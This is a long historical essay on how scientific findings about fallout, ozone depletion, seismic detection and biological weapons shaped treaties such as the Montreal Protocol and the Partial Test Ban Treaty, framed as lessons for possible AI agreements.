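# When scientific evidence moved governments toward or away from treaties, from nuclear fallout to AI

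## How a scientific finding can affect a treaty

A treaty is a binding written agreement between states. Since the 1950s, governments have negotiated several about dangers that only scientists could measure, such as radioactive fallout, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer. Governments sometimes acted on researchers' findings, and sometimes ignored them or paid for their own research. Historians and political scientists still argue over how much the findings mattered compared with money, military advantage and public pressure. People who worry about artificial intelligence now study this history to learn whether evidence of danger could lead governments to an agreement on AI.

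A common example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut back chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that screens out harmful ultraviolet light. In the usual telling, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and governments responded with a treaty. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of alarming events in the history of other technologies, lists both the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol as results of the discovery.

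The discovery of the ozone hole can hardly explain the Vienna Convention, unless word of it spread before publication. An article in EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* series says world leaders acted quickly after the discovery, but it dates the convention to March 1985, two months before the British paper came out. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, and that it could have had natural causes. The assessment that attributed it to CFCs appeared in March 1988, six months after the signing. Science may still have mattered a great deal. Benedick calls it the indispensable element, and the theory that CFCs threaten ozone dates from 1974. Judging its influence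 requires knowing which finding reached whom, and when.

### What a finding can be about

The most familiar kind of evidence is evidence of harm, which shows that an activity is causing damage or will cause it. Such evidence is often irrelevant to decisions about weapons, because their owners want them to cause harm. A general deciding whether to give up a weapon cares more about evidence of usefulness, which concerns whether a weapon or technology does what its owners want. Anyone about to sign an agreement also has reason to care about evidence of detectability, which concerns whether a violation would be noticed.

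A government usually can't do much with evidence of harm until the harm has been attributed to a cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, distinguishes detection, which shows that a system has changed without giving reasons, from attribution, which identifies the causes (definitions reproduced on ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions* page). Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, describe attribution as explaining an observed change by multiple causal factors, so the answer is often a set of shares and seldom a single cause. For treaties, attribution means showing both which cause produced an observed effect and whose activity was responsible. The scientific definition doesn't strictly require the second part, but diplomats need it.

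In a hypothetical case, two states, North and South, share a polluted lake, and each has one paper mill on the shore. A bleaching chemical adds $10 million a year to the value of each mill's output for its own state, but each mill's waste kills fish and costs each state $6 million a year in lost catch. When both mills discharge waste, each state gains $10 million and loses $12 million, so both are $2 million worse off than if neither mill used the chemical. Yet neither state will stop alone, because it would give up $10 million to save $6 million. An agreement to stop together is worth only $2 million a year to each state, and new findings can easily widen that margin or eliminate it.

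Suppose biologists had first put the damage at $4 million per mill for each state. Two mills would then cost each state $8 million, less than the $10 million it earns, and there would be nothing to negotiate. Raising the estimate to $6 million creates the case for an agreement. Raising it to $11 million removes that case, because each state would then save more than it loses by shutting off its own discharge, whatever its neighbor does. With these numbers, evidence of harm favors a treaty only if the damage is between $5 million and $10 million. More alarming findings do not always make a treaty more likely, because past some point governments will act without one.

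A finding can also change where the damage falls without changing the total. Suppose a study of the currents shows that the waste from both mills drifts to the southern shore, so that each mill costs South $12 million a year and North nothing. South shuts off its own discharge and badly wants North to do the same. North might have signed a treaty the year before, but now it has no reason to unless South pays it between $10 million and $12 million a year. The same study has moved the two governments in opposite directions. A study could also show that the mills aren't responsible. If a parasite is killing the fish, a ban on the chemical would cost each state $10 million a year without reducing the damage.

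Evidence about how useful the chemical is can also change the prospects for a treaty. With the original damage of $6 million, the states would have no reason to agree if trials showed that the chemical adds $14 million a year to each mill's output, because stopping together would save each state only $12 million. If trials showed that it adds just $5 million, agreement would be easy but almost unnecessary, because each state would do better to stop on its own. A treaty signed at that point would still bind both states if a chemist later made the bleach work properly. But it would be a mistake to see the treaty as a great sacrifice, and the same is true when governments renounce a weapon that their own experts have told them is not very useful.

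This assumes that both states keep their word. If South stops while North secretly continues, South gives up $10 million to save $6 million, leaving it $4 million worse off than with no agreement. Both governments therefore have less reason to join if the waste is found to break down within an hour, before any patrol boat could sample it, and more reason if a cheap test can detect traces in the mud months later. Such evidence affects verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. It can also change what an agreement covers, since the two states may decide to restrict only the chemicals they can test for. If the only reliable test requires inspectors inside the mills, a government that guards its trade secrets may refuse even though the science is sound.

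Real governments do not weigh all the gains and losses in a single account. The people who lose the fish are rarely the people who own the mill, and a ministry that talks mostly to the mill's owners may never believe the biologists' figure.

### When a finding arrives

A problem has to get onto governments' agenda before they will negotiate over it. A fairly weak finding can put it there, because a plausible suspicion is enough to justify a meeting or a research budget. Negotiators need much more specific information: which substances to restrict, how much to cut them and by what date.

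The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines the formal steps that come next. Adoption fixes the text and, at an international conference, normally requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state to its terms, but does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. Between signature and ratification, a government has time to seek approval at home, often from a legislature, and a finding that comes out during this time can still change the result of a vote, though it is too late to change the text. Many treaties enter into force only once a fixed number of states have consented, and some also require that states of a certain category be among them. Under such a rule, evidence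 may do more to bring a treaty into force by persuading one large producer than by persuading twenty small ones.

Scientific findings that emerge after a treaty is made can lead governments to strengthen it or withdraw from it. Parties can strengthen a treaty by amending it, which requires the same formalities as the original. If the treaty has no amendment rule of its own, every party must consent to the change. Many treaties also allow a party to withdraw after a period of notice, and a government might do so if, for instance, tests suggest that a forbidden weapon would work after all.

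Governments that expect the science to keep changing can design a treaty to allow for it. A framework convention is a treaty that sets up cooperation and research and leaves binding limits to later agreements. Its provisions are general and the details can follow later, according to the *framework convention* entry on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental law. The later agreement is usually a protocol, which here means an agreement added to a convention, usually containing the specific limits. The approach is fairly new and used mainly in environmental law, and Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, notes that framework conventions have no legal definition or fixed model. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the arrangement makes treaty-making simpler and faster.

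Governments that disagree about the science can first sign a convention to share data, then negotiate limits in a later protocol. Two countries could agree this year to pool their fish counts and water samples, for example, and argue about limits once the counts are in. The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol followed this pattern. Science may have influenced the convention, the protocol and each later amendment differently, so it is hard to say simply that science produced "the treaty". The ozone assessment of March 1988 came too late to influence the signing of the Montreal Protocol, but in time for the later tightening of its limits.

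### Four tests of influence

Governments often give scientific reasons for their decisions, and scientists like to believe their work had influence, so claims of influence need checking. Political scientists do this through process tracing, which means systematically examining evidence from within a single case to see which explanation it supports. David Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts such evidence by what it can prove. Failing a "hoop test" eliminates an explanation, but passing proves little. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it. Collier illustrates both with a Sherlock Holmes story in which somebody drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only a member of the household could have put curry in the dish, which incriminates the household and rules out the stranger whom the police suspect.

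Four tests of this sort are useful for treaties.

**Did the finding come before the decision?** This is a hoop test, so a finding that fails it cannot explain the decision. The 1988 assessment fails it as an explanation of the Montreal signing in 1987. But publication and signing dates can mislead, because officials may see a draft months before a journal prints it, and a cabinet may decide long before its diplomats sign. Collier stresses that the strength of a piece of evidence depends on the background assumptions. A late publication date rules out a finding only if nobody involved in the decision had heard of it earlier.

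**Do insiders' records cite the finding?** The closest thing to proof is a private memo or set of minutes in which an official changes position after a briefing and gives the briefing as the reason. Public speeches are much weaker evidence, because a government may cite science for a choice it made on other grounds. Recollections fall somewhere in between. Benedick, for example, was describing a fight he had won eighteen years earlier. A lack of records does not show that the finding had no effect, since officials do not write everything down and governments keep some files closed.

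**Did states that received the same finding behave differently?** According to Benedick, the European Community led the opposition to controls on CFCs while the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries were ready to act, although all of them had the same uncertain science. The science alone cannot explain that split. Each state's interests may be part of the explanation, which political scientists contrast with the influence of expert networks. States may also have judged the same finding differently. In *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue that whether an assessment changes anyone's behavior depends on its salience, credibility and legitimacy to each audience, meaning roughly whether people find it relevant to their decisions, believe it and think it was produced fairly. A split among states therefore does not show that the finding had no effect; the study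 of the lake currents affected both governments, and they ended up further apart.

**Would another cause have sufficed?** Answering this requires a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened without the finding. If a cheap substitute for the bleach had come on the market the same year as the fish study, both mills might have switched anyway. This question is probably the hardest of the four, partly because rival causes are often connected. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that competing explanations need not exclude one another. For example, the substitute may exist only because a chemical company read the fish study and expected a ban, in which case both the study and the substitute contributed to the switch.

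Collier accepts that a single decisive test is rare in social science and that researchers mostly have to combine weaker ones, ruling out explanations as Sherlock Holmes rules out suspects. This is harder when researchers, unlike Holmes, don't start with a short list of possibilities.

### Why successful cases mislead

Researchers also have to choose which cases to study, and starting with the treaties that were signed, though tempting, can mislead them. Barbara Geddes (1990) illustrated the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* with an example from economics. Scholars trying to explain rapid growth in poorer countries had concentrated on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over labor, and many of these scholars concluded that repressing workers helps an economy grow.

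Geddes tested the theory that labor repression promotes growth by scoring developing countries from 1 to 4 on repression and comparing the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a wider set of developing countries that included slow growers, the figure fell to 7 percent and the slope turned slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones. The pattern that had persuaded people came from their choice of countries, though Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a test with only two variables cannot do that.

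A striking scientific paper may appear shortly before each of several environmental treaties by coincidence, because scientists publish striking papers all the time. No one can tell whether the papers made a difference unless they also look at the papers that no treaty followed and the treaties that governments signed without any new finding.

The choice of outcome also matters. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, describes how debates about such bias get stuck on disagreements over what the outcome is and what the proper frame of comparison is. If the outcome is the existence of a treaty, the ozone story is a single success with nothing within it to compare. Researchers who study how strict the controls were can instead compare what governments knew at each step, from a convention without limits to a protocol with partial cuts and later amendments that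 went much further.

Scholars who studied East Asia picked countries by region, but growth there was unusually high, so the effect was much the same as picking countries for their growth. Picking famous cases may distort the history of treaties in a similar way. Signed agreements leave behind archives, anniversaries and negotiators' memoirs, so they are much easier to come across than a scientific finding that led to no negotiations.

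## Radioactive fallout and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1954–1963

On March 1, 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb had a yield of 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT). The US government had marked off a danger zone the size of New England, but heavy fallout, the radioactive debris of the explosion, came down well outside it. According to History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing*, the fallout landed on four inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died and several others fell seriously ill.

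The bomb was twice as powerful as its designers had estimated and produced much more fallout than the public had been led to expect. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used samples from the boat to calculate that a hydrogen bomb could produce a thousand times as much fallout as an ordinary atomic bomb, according to Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009).

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Research on fallout explains a good deal of how the treaty came about. The Environment & Society Portal's *Strontium 90* traces the treaty to protests that followed a 1957 paper on radioactivity in human bones. But fallout research doesn't explain why the treaty still allowed underground tests. Scientists had also studied whether anyone could detect a secret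 underground test, and their findings made a complete ban harder to negotiate.

### From the stratosphere to children's bones

A large nuclear explosion throws some of its debris into the stratosphere, where winds can carry it around the world. The debris includes strontium-90, a radioactive form of strontium that takes about 28 years to decay by half. Rain and snow gradually bring it down to the soil. Because strontium is chemically similar to calcium, plants absorb it, and it passes into the milk of cows that eat them. About half the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, the Committee for Nuclear Information's booklet for parents in St. Louis, Missouri. The body builds strontium-90 into teeth and bones, and its radiation can reach the bone marrow that makes blood cells.

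Only part of the strontium in food reaches the bones, because the body takes up calcium more readily. Kulp and Slakter estimated that the average American diet in 1957 contained about 6.5 strontium units. A strontium unit is one picocurie of radioactivity from strontium-90 per gram of calcium. Bone in balance with that diet would contain about a quarter as much, or 1.6 units. Young children would come close to this level if the diet stayed the same for a decade. Adults replace the calcium in their bones slowly and would reach only 20 to 30 percent of it.

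The first large measurements of fallout in people were secret. The Atomic Energy Commission, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, ran Project Sunshine to find out how much fallout people were absorbing. According to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021), the project collected more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. Scientists at one of the project's laboratories, at Columbia University, published some of the first worldwide figures. *Strontium-90 in man* (Kulp, Eckelmann and Schulert, 1957) put the average strontium-90 level in human bone in the fall of 1955 at 0.12 units, about one ten-thousandth of the official permissible limit.

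A few of their samples, however, had ten times the average, and they expected the average to rise to 1 or 2 units from strontium that earlier tests had already released. Even 2 units would have been well under 1 percent of the limit. A follow-up paper, *Strontium-90 in man, II*, gave an average of about 0.7 units for children in North America and Europe and roughly a tenth of that for adults. Averages over the whole population had therefore understated how much strontium children were absorbing.

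In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed that countries collect baby teeth to track children's exposure. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, took up the idea that December. Teeth have two advantages over bone. Healthy children shed them, so researchers don't have to wait for an autopsy, and the crown of a tooth stops exchanging minerals once it has formed. Rosenthal, who ran the survey's laboratory at Washington University with a federal grant of $197,454, describes the crown in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* as a permanent record of the diet at the time it grew.

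Volunteers handed out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and every child who gave a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The survey eventually gathered about 320,000 teeth. Staff sorted them by tooth type, the child's place and date of birth, and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed, then ground them in batches to measure the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium.

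Louise Reiss, the physician in charge, published the results for 20,439 teeth in *Science* in late 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) showed that teeth and bones that develop in the same surroundings take up strontium and calcium in the same ratio, so teeth could be measured in place of bone. Among bottle-fed children, the average strontium-90 level in incisors rose from 0.188 units for those born in late 1951 to 0.588 for those born in late 1954.

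Reiss's published figures showed that strontium-90 in baby teeth had tripled, to a level still low by official standards. Many accounts of the survey quote a much larger increase. Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland*, reports that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. But children usually start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could have collected the teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade.

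The survey also measured exposure and not illness. Its organizers wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years, but never did.

### Tiny risks and large numbers

By the late 1950s nobody could seriously deny that strontium-90 was getting into people. The argument was over whether such small amounts hurt them. Large doses of radiation plainly cause cancer, and physicians were observing the long-term effects among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some scientists thought that doses below a certain threshold do no lasting harm. Others thought that the risk is proportional to the dose, so even the smallest dose carries some risk. Scientists could not tell which view was right from studies of people exposed to high doses.

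If fallout gave each person an added 1 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer, someone whose risk was already 15 percent would see it rise to 15.001 percent, an increase hardly anyone would notice or worry about. But the world had about three billion people in 1960, so the same added risk would mean about 30,000 deaths. Officials could therefore truthfully call the danger to any one child tiny while protesters truthfully warned that the tests would kill tens of thousands of people.

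Nobody could have checked this estimate by counting deaths, since the 30,000 would be scattered among 450 million other deaths from cancer. The estimate also assumes that there is no threshold dose below which radiation causes no cancer. If there is one, and everybody's dose is below it, the number of deaths is zero.

Linus Pauling, who had won the 1954 Nobel Prize in chemistry, calculated the total harm and charged that the tests conducted through 1958 would eventually cause about a million seriously defective births and two million deaths of embryos and newborns. Thousands of American scientists, and even more abroad, signed the petitions against testing that he circulated starting in 1957. Edward Teller, a physicist who had promoted the hydrogen bomb, preferred to compare individual risks. He argued that cigarettes would shorten lives far more than fallout (Richards and Zavales, 1996,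 *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). In Life magazine he even suggested that the radiation "may conceivably be helpful".

Pauling's petition showed that many scientists were worried, but it could not establish how low doses of radiation affect health. Estimates of the deaths from fallout still differ greatly. Alvarez and Mangano cite a US government figure of 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans from worldwide fallout, and an economist's estimate of 395,000 to 695,000 excess American deaths from the Nevada tests alone.

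By the late 1950s, while the science was still uncertain, polls found that a majority of Americans considered fallout a "real danger". The historian Toshihiro Higuchi argues in *Political Fallout* that fallout became unacceptable through the "politics of risk", a worldwide struggle over how uncertain the science was, how much risk people should have to accept and what governments should do about it.

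In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), President John F. Kennedy conceded that the number of victims of fallout might seem "statistically small" next to natural hazards. He still supported the treaty, arguing that even one death mattered and that the tests polluted the air of countries that had never consented to them. Neither argument depended on knowing how many people fallout would kill, although he did assume that it would harm someone.

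### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Evidence that fallout was harmful helped produce an alternative to a complete test ban, which was to reduce fallout by testing underground. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test program at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, recalled that worries about fallout stimulated the development of underground testing. In 1956 his staff had waited up to three weeks for winds that would blow debris in an acceptable direction. On September 19, 1957, the United States carried out Rainier, the first nuclear explosion to be fully contained underground, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons.

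Underground tests were also much harder to police. A buried explosion that releases no debris can be recognized from a distance only by its seismic waves, the vibrations it sends through the Earth. Earthquakes produce similar waves all the time, so a monitoring network has to identify the cause of each tremor it detects.

President Dwight Eisenhower wanted experts to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but he gave in, and scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958. This Conference of Experts had little trouble with tests in the air and the ocean, which could be detected from sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. For underground tests, the scientists had data from only one explosion, Rainier.

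They accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move downward at some of them. The method requires clear recordings from several stations, so identifying smaller explosions takes a denser network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, plus ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit.

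The experts called this a "workable and effective control system". The day after they finished, Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a treaty and offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. At this point, evidence that tests could be detected was helping the cause of a ban.

New seismic evidence soon made a test ban harder to negotiate. In October 1958, just before the talks opened, the United States conducted the Hardtack II tests, which included several underground explosions. American seismologists concluded that an explosion of a given size made a weaker signal than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would resemble it. In January 1959 the US delegation told the Soviets that the proposed network could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000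 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

Another blow came from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US military. At Teller's suggestion, its scientists had studied how a cheater might muffle a test. An ordinary buried explosion permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong wave. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker. They calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of 300. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima would then produce the same signal as an ordinary one-kiloton explosion.

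Soviet scientists dismissed as speculation the idea that a large cavity could muffle an underground nuclear test. But Hans Bethe, one of the two physicists who defended it at Geneva, was a leading American supporter of a test ban, so it was more than a pretext invented by the ban's opponents. It was less clear that the method was practical. A US panel thought a tenfold reduction in the signal more likely. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million trying to prepare a cavity for a small experiment without beginning construction, and it wasn't trying to keep the work secret.

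The American and Soviet governments sent their scientists back to Geneva in November 1959 to resolve the dispute over the new seismic data. According to Kai-Henrik Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), the scientists split along national lines. The Americans fitted the measurements with the equation M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviets used M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2.

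This matters because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000. They disagreed largely over which measurements to trust. The Soviets excluded readings from stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers away, where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. The Americans kept them, which lowered the average magnitude.

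Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their arguments, and the Americans had no instructions to stress disagreement. The American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a ban. Still, the scientists split entirely along national lines over the data. The data were uncertain enough for each side to reach the conclusion that suited its government without obviously cheating.

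Romney's figures for the Soviet Union and China turned out to be badly wrong. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists had learned by the early 1970s that almost no earthquakes there each year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion. The incorrect estimate had influenced the talks because it was the best that American officials had, and because they thought an underestimate would be dangerous.

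### The deadlock over inspections

Because many tremors were expected to be ambiguous, the negotiations came to depend on inspections. The Soviets suspected that inspectors would be spies, and the Americans feared secret tests in a closed society. In February 1960 the United States offered to exclude underground tests below magnitude 4.75, then thought to be about 20 kilotons, from the treaty and asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the magnitude limit a month later, but they rejected the inspection quota and also wanted a moratorium on the smaller tests.

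The testing pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest series ever. It exploded a bomb of more than 50 megatons that October.

Better research then narrowed the disagreement. In 1962 American scientists lowered their estimate of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union from 100 a year to about 40. American negotiators reduced their demand to between 8 and 10 inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. The two sides never agreed on a number.

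Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unexplained, but they could not determine which number was right, because how many chances to cheat a country can tolerate is a political judgment. Richards and Zavales complain that governments kept asking technical experts to make that judgment. Agreeing on a number might not have been enough anyway. At congressional hearings in March 1963, Romney testified that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200, and a comprehensive treaty did not appear to have the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate.

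Leaving underground tests out of the ban avoided the problem of verifying them. Kennedy told Americans that the treaty covered only tests "that we ourselves can police" and required no inspectors or control posts. Its scope matched what each government believed it could detect from outside the other's territory.

### Why governments signed in 1963

The evidence on fallout does not easily explain why governments agreed to a partial ban in 1963 rather than earlier. Eisenhower proposed a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean in April 1959, and Khrushchev refused. The United States and Britain offered a draft of a partial ban in August 1962, but the Soviets rejected it because it permitted underground tests. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban, for the first time without demanding a moratorium on underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished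 the text in ten days, and it was almost the same as the 1962 draft. The fallout studies came early enough to have influenced the decision, but most of their findings had been public for years.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 better explains the timing. It brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and both softened their positions on monitoring soon afterward. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later recalled that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)*, 2016). Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of the antinuclear group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months that followed.

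But the Cuban missile crisis does not explain why the two governments chose this particular treaty, and Khrushchev took more than eight months after the crisis to accept one. A partial ban was the only kind available because the inspection talks had failed. It had probably also become easier to accept, because testing in the atmosphere was now less useful to both governments. Both had just completed enormous test series in the atmosphere, and both now had experience of testing underground. American strategists had also lost interest in very large warheads, which were the main reason to test in the open air. Kennedy said in his address that the United States had deliberately chosen weapons of lower yield.

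Kennedy also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and he warned that more countries would soon be able to build one. The address gives four reasons for the treaty: lower tension, less fallout, fewer nuclear powers and a slower arms race. Because it was a public speech, it is weak evidence of which reason moved him.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, received the tooth survey's results and discussed them with him. Alvarez and Mangano also quote a recollection, published in 1965, of Kennedy learning that rain washes fallout out of the clouds. He asked whether it was in the rain outside, then looked out of the window in silence for several minutes. The story suggests that he cared about fallout, but it does not show that this changed his decisions. In April 1962, several months after Reiss's paper came out, he had approved new atmospheric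 tests because he thought Soviet testing required them.

Fallout may have mattered more in the Senate. Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, testified in August 1963 that the buildup of fallout in people was a critical reason to approve the treaty. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped lead the campaign against testing and so was not a neutral judge, believed that letters from well-informed parents had won over the senators. Kennedy also had to win over the military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the treaty on conditions that included an extensive program of underground tests. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

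That vote would have been unlikely if the treaty had ended all testing. Governments probably would not have singled out the atmosphere if fallout had not been an issue, because a government that cares only about the arms race gains little from moving tests underground. Higuchi argues that the ban began as an arms control measure and came to serve two purposes, limiting both the arms race and pollution. The treaty's text supports him, since it states the aim of ending radioactive contamination of the environment and forbids even an underground explosion if the debris crosses a border.

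Rubinson (2016) rates the scientists' achievements lower in *Redefining Science*, arguing that the US government ultimately withstood the antinuclear scientists and redefined science as a technical activity in the service of national security. The two views can be reconciled, because governments gave the scientists much of what they wanted on fallout but very little of what many of them wanted on weapons.

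### Less fallout and more tests

The pollution declined, but not at once, because debris already in the stratosphere kept coming down. According to Rosenthal's measurements, strontium-90 in St. Louis milk reached a monthly peak of 38 units in June 1963, averaged 20 units in the first half of 1964, and had fallen to about 9 by 1967. It then hardly fell for several years. Rosenthal suspected that new strontium was still entering the environment, and France and China, which had not joined the treaty, were still testing in the atmosphere.

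Nuclear testing became more frequent after the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union conducted 434 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1963, or about 24 a year. Over the next three decades, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, or about 50 a year. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty does not appear to have constrained the superpowers' development of nuclear weapons.

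The dispute at Geneva led the US Department of Defense to increase government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. By the end of the decade, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. A comprehensive test ban treaty did not open for signature until 1996. By May 2025 it had still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, had not done so (Knox, 2025, *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States*).

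## Biological weapons: expert assessments and the US renunciation, 1969–1972

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and do only defensive research, without waiting for other countries to do the same. In April 1972, governments began signing a treaty that banned the weapons. Fallout research had concerned the harm that nuclear tests did to bystanders, but Nixon's advisers mostly discussed evidence about whether biological weapons could do anything for the United States that its other weapons couldn't.

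The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of poison gas and germs in war, but it did not stop states from acquiring and stockpiling these weapons (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). The United States had still not ratified it by 1969.

### What the American program could do

The US biological weapons program began in 1942. By the late 1960s the Army had the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, both lethal diseases. It also had agents of three other diseases, intended to disable people temporarily, and two toxins (poisons made by living things).

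Jonathan Tucker describes the Army's secret trials in *Biological warfare* (2000), his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history of the program. In 1964 a series called Shady Grove tested live agents at night over the mid-Pacific. A jet released infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats that carried caged monkeys and formed a line up to 100 miles long. In the largest test, a 32-mile-long cloud traveled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If it drifted at right angles to its length, it swept about 1,900 square miles, more than six times the land area of New York City.

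The Army ran these tests over open water in a steady breeze. Results on land were harder to predict. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, acknowledged considerable uncertainty about how terrain and weather would affect some agents.

The US biological arsenal appears to have been modest by the government's own figures, although Tucker writes that the Army made large volumes of agent. According to the interagency report, the United States had no large stock of powdered agents for use against people, no missiles ready to deliver them and only eight spray tanks for aircraft. The whole program cost about $36 million a year. Much of what Nixon gave up was the ability to build a larger arsenal quickly, since a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days.

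### The review of 1969

On April 30, 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. He expected criticism of the programs to grow, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). On the same day, Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave the testimony printed in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). On May 28, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, issued National Security Study Memorandum 59, which ordered departments to study the foreign threat, the weapons' usefulness and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol.

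Meselson had opposed biological weapons since 1963, when he worked for the government's arms control agency. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research center in Maryland, where a colonel told him the Army made anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that a cheap weapon of mass killing was the last thing the United States should want to introduce.

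Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and offered to write him papers. He also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and says that it got Nixon interested in the subject. The novel probably did not prompt the review, because Kissinger's letter of thanks, listed by the Meselson CBW Archive, is dated June 23, almost four weeks after he ordered the review. Meselson's paper from that September, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, dealt with ratifying a ban on use. Wampler reports that Meselson also gave Kissinger studies showing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use.

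The President's Science Advisory Committee went further that summer, recommending that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed the recommendation in a memo to Kissinger on October 22.

The Pentagon was divided. In a summary for an October 30 meeting, National Security Council staff wrote that Laird's office wanted to keep only defensive research. Every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

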